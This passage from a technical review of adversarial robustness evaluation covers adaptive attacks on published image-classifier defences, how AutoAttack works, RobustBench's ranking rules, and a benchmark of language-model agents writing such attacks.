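Some of these signs were visible in the ICLR papers. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack, but only 67% on attack images prepared on another network. In the Defense-GAN paper, an attack with no limit on the size of the changes fooled the strongest model on fewer than 5% of images.

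Carlini and colleagues also advise comparing attacks image by image. If a model has perfect clean accuracy, one attack breaks 40% of the images and another breaks a different 40%, average accuracy is 60% under each attack. But an attacker can use both, so robust accuracy is at most 20%. For a randomised defence, they suggest fixing the random choices and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the cause is probably a bug in the attack rather than the randomness.

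A defence can pass all these checks and still be weak. Black-box attacks, for example, often do badly against randomised defences, so they may not reveal the masking. Carlini and colleagues say their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that Mądry's defence does not meet every item on it. They think it matters far more that developers try seriously to break their own defence.

### Thirteen defences with tests of their own

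Developers did start trying. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen defences from leading conferences and weakened every one. Three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive test. Most of the others had one that was too weak, often because the developers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence. The results for six of the defences on CIFAR-10 show how varied the flaws were:

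| Defence | Claimed | Measured | Flaw in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% | No attack that could cope with jumps |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic |
| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.01) | 48% | 0% | Steps too few and too small |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 44% | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |
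| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | No averaging over random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Loss that could rise without changing the label |

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the network's scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps. The resulting 0.2% means that the defence destroyed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training would have given by itself.

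Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels. Its developers had tested it with only ten steps of PGD, and it had no gradient masking for a stronger attack to overcome. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Restarts and a different kind of attack removed the remaining accuracy.

The defence in the last row has one detector per class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but this doesn't change the label if the true class's score rises as much. For example, if the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class 3, an attack that adds 4 to both increases its loss as intended, but the true class still wins by 9 to 7. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative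 to the others, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Developers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results. The team chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result does not prove that every defence of the period was weak. But the team chose them before knowing which would fail and reported them all. Some of the ideas may also have merit. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, and a network trained on such images kept about 10% accuracy under attack even without the reconstruction step or any adversarial training. Mixup inference added almost nothing, because its underlying network already had 42.5% accuracy under attack.

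### Breaking the error-correcting codes

The error-correcting defence uses an idea from telecommunications, where extra bits let a receiver recover a message despite errors. It gives each of the ten classes a code word of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each bit. With four bits, "cat" might be 0110 and "dog" 1101. If the networks output 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the nearest code word is 0110, so the answer is "cat". An attacker has to fool several networks at once, and a change that fools one may not fool the others because each has learned a different task.

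The defence's developers reported 57% accuracy under attack at the usual budget and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. They took the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking, but a sound attack at 0.5 should have reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the code. Each network ended in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm, converted the results into probabilities and took another logarithm to compute the loss. Some of these operations cancel out mathematically, but computing them with rounded numbers can ruin the gradient. For example, the sigmoid of 20 is about 0.999999998, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is zero.

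The attack removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced the cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's, and accuracy fell below 20%. Changing the model in this way is legitimate because an attacker may use any version of it to work out how to alter an image, so long as the altered image fools the original.

Three routine improvements brought it below 5%. The team targeted each of the nine wrong labels separately, ran each of these attacks from five random starts, and kept any successful image found during a run instead of checking only the last one. This meant 45 runs of up to 100 steps per image but required no new technique. Tramèr and colleagues say that the tools for their work as a whole already existed and that developers had not used them carefully enough.

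### Can a program do this work?

All these attacks took a lot of expert labour. Athalye's team spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defences than attacking them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the work, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that blocks it. They noted that RobustBench's AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that the team had broken completely. Their argument is convincing for a fixed attack, but less so for a program that reads each defence's code and designs an attack for it, as a human expert would.

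Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models can tailor attacks to defences. They began with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified versions of real defences from a self-study course. The language model gets the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered ones.

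General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that follows the steps a human would take, and the best results on real code came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model by the company Anthropic:

| Step completed | Real implementations, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the classifier on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
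| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

The same model broke 13 of the 24 textbook versions (54%) and 21% of the real ones. The gap was much wider for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke 75% of the textbook versions and about 13% of the real ones. The paper gives the number of real ones that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke as 6 in one place and 9 in another.

Much of this gap comes from difficulty with the code rather than with security. In 20 of its 51 attempts, the better model failed before it could run the classifier properly. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have. Gradient masking also stopped them. In one case, the model replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented one, the sum of the pixel values, which gave it no information about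 how to fool the classifier. When a gradient existed but was not useful for the attack, the agent never found the right fix.

Even a perfect attacker might not break all 51 defences. Mądry's network, for example, keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. The results also date from early 2025, and newer models are far better at programming, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

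Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, still quotes these 2025 figures and proposes a more conventional tool, a program that has over 50 ready-made attacks and first screens a model for gradient masking. Talluri, an independent researcher, reports that 92% of the cases it flagged on CIFAR-10 were genuine. That figure does not measure how much masking the program missed, and missing it is the more dangerous error because a weak defence would then pass as a strong one.

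## AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks

Tailored attacks take too much expert labour to be the routine test for every new defence. Most developers relied on PGD instead, but its result depends on settings they choose. Croce and Hein tested a 2019 network trained with a method called feature scattering, whose developers had claimed 60.6% accuracy under attack. They ran PGD for 100 steps from each of five random starts. With steps of 0.8 on the 0-to-255 scale and the usual cross-entropy loss, the network kept 67.4% accuracy. With steps of 16 it kept 57.3%, and with steps of 16 and a different loss it kept 46.6%. AutoAttack, their own set of four attacks, lowered its accuracy to 36.6%.

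Larger steps don't always make an attack stronger. Mądry's network kept 46.5% accuracy under PGD with steps of 16, but 44.8% with steps of 2. A developer who tries only one setting can therefore get a figure that is far too high without noticing. Croce and Hein fixed every setting of AutoAttack in advance and used the same values for all models and datasets, so the person running the test has nothing to tune.

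### Auto-PGD and its shrinking steps

AutoAttack begins with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 16, twice the budget, which can carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Such steps explore the whole region but jump over small improvements nearby. APGD therefore checks its progress at fixed points and halves the step size if the search has stalled. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Either of two conditions triggers the halving:

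- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Suppose 15 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. That is only 68%, so the step size drops from 16 to 8, and APGD continues from the altered image with the highest loss so far. The condition about the highest loss detects runs that go in circles, where a few large drops cancel many small gains. APGD also uses momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move.

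Ordinary PGD gains little from extra steps. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, and the loss levelled off early except at very small step sizes, which did no better in the end. When APGD has more steps, it explores for longer, and its loss rises more slowly but ends higher.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The step size is only half of the problem, because cross-entropy can leave an attack without a usable gradient. A network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit and written $z_i$. It then converts the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

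$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

If the network gives the correct label $y$ a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms are tiny. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, as happened with the error-correcting codes.

Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

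$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\max} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit among the wrong labels, while $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the model's prediction changes.

Take three labels with logits 5, 3 and 1, where the correct label comes first. The loss is

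$$\frac{3 - 5}{5 - 1} = -0.5.$$

The probability of the correct label is 0.867, so the wrong labels' probabilities, which weight the terms of the cross-entropy gradient, add up to 0.133. This makes the gradient large enough for PGD to use. If all the logits are multiplied by 1,000, the network gives the same answer for every image, and the DLR loss is still −2,000/4,000 = −0.5. But the probability of the closest wrong label is now about $e^{-2000}$, or $10^{-869}$, far below the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The computer stores it as 0 and the correct label's probability as exactly 1. Every term of the cross-entropy gradient is then zero, so PGD does not change the image.

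The denominator also affects which changes raise the loss most. The correct label leads by 2 whether the logits are 5, 3 and 3 or 5, 3 and 1, but the loss is −1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. The attack therefore raises the loss most by pushing one wrong label's logit well above those of the other wrong labels.

A network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 had this scaling problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and APGD with cross-entropy lowered it only to 79.7%. Nearly all the values in its gradient were exactly zero. Croce and Hein divided its logits by constants of up to 1,000, which doesn't change its predictions, and PGD became far more effective. APGD with a version of the DLR loss lowered accuracy to 41.2% without rescaling. Atzmon and colleagues had claimed 43.2%, so the problem had not misled them.

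Across 43 models, the loss made a bigger difference than the step size. With cross-entropy, the best version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% and APGD left 54.0%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%, and almost all of that drop came from a few models with masked gradients. On Mądry's network, the basic DLR loss was slightly less effective than cross-entropy, leaving an accuracy of 46.0% rather than 44.8%.

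AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, which takes each of the nine wrong labels in turn and tries to raise its logit $z_t$ above the correct one:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

The denominator has to change because the old one would make the loss a constant −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked label, leaving the attack nothing to improve. Targeting lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry's network from 46.0% to 44.3%, and that of one other defence from 48.4% to 35.9%.

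### FAB and Square Attack

APGD looks for the worst image within the budget. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), instead looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The attack succeeds if that change is within the budget.

The earlier two-pixel classifier, with the score $s = 0.1a - 0.2b - 0.2$, gives the picture of a cat at (120, 50) a score of 1.8. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second by the same amount $t$ lowers the score by $0.3t$, so the score reaches zero at $t = 6$, at the picture (114, 56). Since 6 is less than the limit of 8, the picture is not robust. The boundary between the two labels is a straight line here, so one calculation is enough. In a deep network the boundary curves, so FAB repeats the calculation from each new point,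 treating the boundary as flat each time.

FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so it avoids the rounding problem of cross-entropy. The original version needs the gradient for every label at each step, which takes too much computation for datasets with many classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that uses only the boundary between the correct label and one wrong label at a time.

Square Attack is a random search that needs only the model's output scores, not its gradients (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, *Square Attack*, 2019). It picks a random square in the image, shifts the pixel values there to the limit of the budget, and keeps the change if the correct label's lead over its closest rival shrinks. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes this lead as $f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$, where $f_k$ is the score for label $k$. The squares get smaller on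 a fixed schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). In AutoAttack, they start at about 80% of the image's area, and the search can query the model up to 5,000 times per image.

Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks against most CIFAR-10 models. It left Mądry's network with 53.1% accuracy, about nine points more than the others did. But it doesn't use gradients, so it is useful for testing defences that mask the gradients the other three need.

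### Running the attacks in sequence

On RobustBench, Croce and colleagues run each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, because attacking an image that has already been broken cannot change the result.

Mądry's network, for example, classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 test images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy runs only once per image, for 100 steps, and reduces this number to 4,475, so the slower attacks have about half as many images to process. After all four attacks, the network still classifies 4,404 images correctly. Each of these has withstood 100 steps of APGD with cross-entropy, 900 steps with the targeted DLR loss, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 queries by Square Attack. A robust model takes longer to test than a weak one because more of its images go through all four attacks.

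The four attacks together break more images than any one of them does alone. On this network, the strongest single attack is APGD with the targeted DLR loss, which fails to break 4,428 images. The other three attacks break 24 of those.

### The retest of published defences

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. They also ran each attack separately on the full test sets. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 scored lower than their developers had claimed. The exception scored 52.84%, compared with a claimed 52.81%. Its developers had tested it using a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes many times more computation per image than AutoAttack.

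The typical error was modest. Among the 28 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031, the median loss was about 4 points. But the results fell into two groups. Seventeen models lost between 0.3 and 5.7 points, ten lost between 11.5 and 40, and none fell in between. Small gaps are what one would expect from tests that were sound but not quite strong enough. In the other group, something in the defence had probably kept the original attack from working. The eight largest losses were:

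| Defence | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training, model A | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 33.9% | 0.3% |
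| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, model B | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 57.2% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 35.4% | 61.3% | 34.2% |

The table shows why Croce and Hein wanted different kinds of attack. The cross-entropy attack left one model with 89.5% accuracy, though FAB and the DLR loss broke that model completely. FAB failed on every image against k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack did best. The targeted DLR loss was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any model.

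The retest also changed the ranking of the defences. Adversarial interpolation and one of the bilateral models had the highest claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 68.7% and 66.9%. Both, like the other six models in the table, turned out to be less robust than Mądry's network, whose robust accuracy was 44.0%. The best measured result was 59.5%, for a network trained on additional photographs.

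Croce and Hein ran nine further tests on defences with random components. They averaged each APGD gradient over 20 random draws and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different draw can restore the correct label. Robust accuracy was lower than claimed in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

### Imbalanced gradients

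Four of the methods in the table have a flaw that *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) identified. Many attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, maximise the margin loss $z_{\max} - z_y$, which is also the numerator of the DLR loss. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the wrong label's logit and one that lowers the correct label's. If the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one even when following the smaller one would succeed.

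Suppose an attack can move an image up to 2 units left or right, and the logits are 5 for the correct label and 3 for a wrong one. Each unit to the right lowers the correct logit by 0.8 and the wrong one by 0.3. An attack that aims to shrink the gap between them therefore moves right, but at the limit the logits are 3.4 and 2.4, and the label has not changed. At the limit on the left, the correct logit has risen to 6.6, but the wrong one has curved upwards to 7. An attack that aimed only to raise the wrong label's logit would have moved left and succeeded.

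The gradient in this example is neither zero nor random, so the usual checks for gradient masking don't detect the problem. Ma and colleagues trace it partly to label smoothing, which assigns some probability to the wrong classes in the training labels. They trained two networks by Mądry's method, one with label smoothing and one without. Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%. Under their own attack, accuracy was 44.7% without smoothing and 44.5% with it, so smoothing had not made the network more robust.

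The Margin Decomposition (MD) attack splits each run of 100 steps into two stages. For the first 20 steps, it uses only one part of the margin loss, raising the wrong logit in one restart and lowering the correct one in the next. For the remaining 80, it uses the full loss. Each stage starts with a step size of 16, which shrinks gradually to zero.

Ma and colleagues also built an ensemble of four attacks to compete with AutoAttack. It keeps FAB and APGD with cross-entropy, but replaces the DLR attack and Square Attack with two versions of MD. Their results for six of the 17 defences were:

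| Defence | PGD | MD alone | AutoAttack | MD ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.45% | 60.19% | 60.05% | 60.00% |
| Mądry's method | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% | 44.45% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% | 36.55% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% | 36.48% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% | 36.25% |
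| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% | 33.84% |

MD alone exposes most of the false robustness that PGD misses, but AutoAttack exposes more. AutoAttack already tests each wrong label separately, which avoids much of the imbalance. The MD ensemble found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 13 of the 17 models, the same on two and higher on two. Its largest improvement was 0.40 points, on feature scattering. On the 11 models that Ma and colleagues did not consider prone to imbalanced gradients, it improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.05 points, or five test images. It also leaves out AutoAttack's only gradient-free attack, so it would probably do worse on a defence like k-Winners-Take-All.

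MD is more attractive as a test that needs less computation, since when used alone it does not have to go through the wrong labels one by one. On nine of those 11 models, it came within 0.8 points of AutoAttack. On the other two, it was off by more than two points, which is too much for ranking models with similar scores.

### How much room is left

The MultiTargeted attack, an older alternative, runs PGD on the margin loss with a different wrong label at each restart. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it was weaker than APGD with the targeted DLR loss on all 17 models. The gap was usually less than half a point, but the adversarial interpolation model kept 66.3% accuracy under MultiTargeted and only 37.5% under the DLR attack. MultiTargeted succeeds on a few images where AutoAttack fails. When developers added it to AutoAttack, the scores of the three leading CIFAR-10 models of 2021 fell by 0.02,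 0.01 and 0.06 points.

Results on Mądry's network are similar, although researchers have attacked it more than almost any other. Croce and colleagues reported that the best and second-best attacks on it differed by 0.03 points, and the second and third by 0.04.

Such close agreement is reassuring, but most of these attacks follow gradients and could all miss the same images. A better check is to compare AutoAttack's score with a proven lower bound. Croce and Hein did this for a classifier of handwritten digits trained for provable robustness at a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 93.96%, and the proofs covered 93.32% of the test images, so no future attack can lower that model's score by more than 0.64 points. The leading CIFAR-10 models have no proof nearly as tight, so we can only infer that their scores have little room to fall from the failure of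 other attacks to lower them much.

Croce and colleagues have said they would replace AutoAttack if another attack without tunable settings consistently performed better with similar compute. Researchers were still using AutoAttack as the reference in 2026. Pan used it as the main measure for fast training methods and added a second set of strong attacks, called CR, which ranked the methods in the same order on all three datasets tested. That supports the ranking but not the exact percentages, since both sets of attacks could overestimate robustness and still produce the same order.

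Talluri lists the reliability of fixed attack sets among the field's open disputes, because new attacks can reverse the order of a leaderboard. Much of this criticism concerns other threat models. In Talluri's tests with several kinds of change, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below the average. A model trained for the ℓ∞ budget can fail badly against changes outside it even if AutoAttack's figure for 8/255 is correct. Talluri also cites a more relevant finding from 2025, in which Li and colleagues showed that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings, so even models from a trusted training method may need more than a standard test.

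Some methods also try to avoid the computation that attacks require. The Robustness Diagnostic Index, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures how well a network separates the classes in its internal features. Talluri reports that it is about 30 times faster than PGD and has a rank correlation with AutoAttack of at least 0.81, which means that the two put at least 90% of model pairs in the same order. That may be good enough to discard weak models early. But the index produces no altered images that others could check, and it gives no upper bound on robust accuracy.

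## How RobustBench ranks defences and what its ranking leaves out

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard that Croce kept for AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues added entry requirements, a place for results from stronger attacks, and a collection of trained models that anyone can download. They designed several of these features to address faults they saw in earlier benchmarks.

### Earlier attempts

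The website robust-ml.org lists developers' claims about their defences alongside the results of attacks by outsiders. Its organisers run no attacks themselves, so a defence that nobody attacks keeps the figure its developers claimed. According to Croce and colleagues, outsiders submit results too rarely for the site to give a full picture of recent work.

DEEPSEC, by Ling and colleagues, ran many attacks on many defences. Carlini objected that it averaged results over attacks, tested defences in threat models they were not trained for, and allowed too large a change to the images. Averaging alone can make a benchmark useless, because a real attacker picks whichever attack works. If nine attacks each leave a classifier with 90% accuracy and a tenth leaves it with none, the average is 81% but the robust accuracy is zero.

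Chen and Gu built a leaderboard around a single attack, RayS, which uses only the label that a classifier outputs. Croce and colleagues rate RayS among the best attacks of its kind, but the accuracies on the leaderboard tended to be even higher than those the defences' developers had measured. Two competitions at the NeurIPS conference, in 2017 and 2018, closed on fixed dates, so each could only find the best defence of its year. All of these judgements come from people who were building a competing benchmark.

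### Which models may enter

Croce and colleagues want to run the same test on every model, so they accept only models on which they expect it to work. A classifier must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

The gradient rule excludes thermometer encoding and other defences that round their input. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, and attacks that don't use them usually do worse. An expert could use BPDA to handle the rounding, but would have to choose a suitable approximation for each defence, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients, so the benchmark lost little by excluding such defences.

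Randomised defences such as ME-Net and mixup inference don't meet the requirement that a model always give the same output for the same image. Attackers can often defeat them by averaging the gradient over random draws, but Tramèr's team showed that this isn't always enough. Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous. Suppose a classifier labels an altered image correctly nine times out of ten. A single test would probably count the image as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one error.

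The ban on optimisation loops excludes Defense-GAN, which searches for a generated image similar to the input before classifying. Computing gradients through such a search is difficult or very computationally intensive, and attackers usually have to design loss functions by hand for each defence.

These rules also exclude some good ideas. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that random noise can improve robustness and make it possible to prove robustness, and that their rules might discourage some research. They have promised to relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded methods. The rules are sensible for a ranking, because one inflated score at the top makes every accurate score look worse, but a defence's absence from the list is not evidence that it is weak.

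### From submission to ranking

To enter a model, a developer opens a request on the project's GitHub page. A public paper must describe the method, and the developer must give the maintainers the checkpoint, which need not be public. The developer also runs RobustBench's program on the 10,000 test images. The program writes a file with the model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack, and the developer adds details such as the robust accuracy reported in the paper. Croce and colleagues give as an example the file for a 2020 model by Rice, Wong and Kolter, which lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% and an accuracy of 53.42% under AutoAttack.

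The maintainers then repeat the evaluation. If developers have run AutoAttack but not yet shared a checkpoint, the entry can appear temporarily, labelled "unverified", and the maintainers may remove it later.

AutoAttack makes some random choices, but repeating the test gives almost the same result each time. Croce and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model with four different random seeds and got an average robust accuracy of 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points, or fewer than two images. Each run took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

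The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. For the leading model of early 2021, these were 66.58% and 66.56%. Outsiders can lower the second figure by submitting results from a stronger attack, including one designed for a single defence.

Another column marks models trained with extra data, because extra data gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. Two entries from the same 2020 paper use the same network design, but the one trained with extra photographs has 65.87% robust accuracy and the other has 57.14%. In 2021 the mark did not cover generated images, so RobustBench listed a model trained on a million of them as using no extra data and explained this only in a note under the model's title.

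Many of the listed models are also in the Model Zoo, RobustBench's collection of checkpoints, and researchers can load any of them with two lines of code. The Model Zoo includes 75 robust CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 budget. The full leaderboard has more, because the maintainers haven't added every model and some developers don't want theirs included. Researchers can now try a new attack on dozens of models instead of the same two they used to attack. In 2021 the files took up 24 gigabytes and cost two dollars a month to store.

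### The k-Winners-Take-All model

A model can meet all three conditions and still get too high a score from AutoAttack. The k-Winners-Take-All network, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, but more than ten points of the drop came from Square Attack, a black-box attack, after the white-box attacks had finished. Carlini's team had listed a black-box attack succeeding where white-box attacks fail as one of the warning signs.

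Square Attack is a random search, so a second run may succeed on an image where the first failed. When Croce and colleagues ran it 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The true robust accuracy is probably even lower, because the attack that Tramèr's team designed for this kind of network reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.2%.

AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack, run after the white-box attacks, lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points (20 of the 10,000 test images). The leaderboard then marks the model's score as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers try further attacks or ask others to do so. In 2021, k-Winners-Take-All was the only model with this mark.

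The warning depends on Square Attack succeeding where the other attacks fail, so a weak defence that resists all four attacks does not trigger it.

### When small differences decide the rank

Some developers trained and tested their models with a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255. That is 7.9/255, so the attacker has slightly less freedom. RobustBench's table of late 2020 listed 45 models besides an ordinary one, and six of them carried a note about this. Four places apart in the middle of the table, the scores differed by only 0.6 points:

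| Rank | Method | Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Adversarial training with early stopping | 8/255 | 53.42% |
| 18 | Self-adaptive training | 0.031 | 53.34% |
| 19 | TRADES | 0.031 | 53.08% |
| 20 | Learnable boundary guided training | 0.031 | 52.86% |
| 21 | Local linearisation | 8/255 | 52.81% |

The accuracy of the TRADES model falls from 84.92% on clean images to 53.08% at a budget of 7.9, or about 4 points for each unit. At that rate, the missing tenth of a unit would lower its accuracy by about 0.4 points, enough to put it below the model in 21st place. The true loss may differ, because accuracy doesn't fall at a constant rate, but it is likely to be much larger than the variation between repeated runs of AutoAttack.

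The models also differ in size and purpose. One entry combines three networks, another is a network made compact by removing many of its weights, and a third uses a method designed to train with little compute. Croce and colleagues mention such differences in notes under the titles. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two such entries is poor evidence that one training method is better than the other.

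### A list without entry rules

Papers With Code 2's *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10* is a list of results that continues the archive of an older site, Papers with Code. It also ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but has only five entries:

| Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Stochastic-LWTA, WideResNet-34-10 | 82.6% |
| Stochastic-LWTA, WideResNet-34-5 | 81.22% |
| Mixed classifier | 68.06% |
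| TRADES-ANCRA, ResNet-18 | 59.7% |
| GLOT-DR | 49.94% |

The two leading models, from 2021, are randomised networks in which units compete to stay active and the winners are chosen partly at random. RobustBench's rules would exclude both. If the 82.6% figure were right, a 2021 network trained without extra data would be more robust than anything on RobustBench today.

There is good reason to doubt the figure, since Croce and Hein retested randomised defences and found lower accuracy than claimed in every case. The list has no column for adaptive tests, so it doesn't show whether anyone has attacked Stochastic-LWTA with knowledge of how its randomness works. Without such a test, the 82.6% can't be compared with RobustBench's scores. The list is also badly out of date, since the mixed classifier in third place ranks eighth in RobustBench's collection.

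### What robustness costs

RobustBench lists clean accuracy but ranks models by robust accuracy alone. It also does not show how accurate a similar network would have been without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the 8/255 leaderboard. Their clean accuracy averages 87.49% and their robust accuracy 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50% on clean images, 12 points more than the average robust model.

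Part of this difference comes from network design, because the best ordinary classifiers use newer and stronger designs. Bunzel therefore also compared 96 robust models with ordinary networks of the same design, or of a related design for the 55 models whose exact design had no published figure. The robust models lost 7.6 points on average, close to the 7.9 points that Mądry's network had lost in 2017. The 41 models with an exact match lost 7.9 points on average, so the substitutes did not change the result much.

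The calculated loss still depends on the choice of ordinary network. For WideResNet-28-10, one of the most common designs, Bunzel uses a published clean accuracy of 96.0%. The ordinary network of this design on RobustBench has only 94.78%, which would reduce the loss by 1.2 points. But many of the robust models had extra training images, which raise clean accuracy too, so the loss from adversarial training alone may be larger than the calculated loss.

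Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $p$ of all images comes from an attacker, a classifier's overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{robust}}.$$

RobustBench's ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The average robust model is more accurate overall than this network only if more than 12% of images are attacked. For the leading model in the collection, which has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, the threshold is 1.5%. These thresholds assume that every error is equally harmful and that the measured robust accuracies are correct, but the difference between them shows how much less clean accuracy robust models now give up. The ten most robust models in Bunzel's comparison have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%.

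Bai and colleagues reduced the cost further by combining an ordinary classifier with a robust one. In the simplest version of this idea, the program takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities:

$$p = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}.$$

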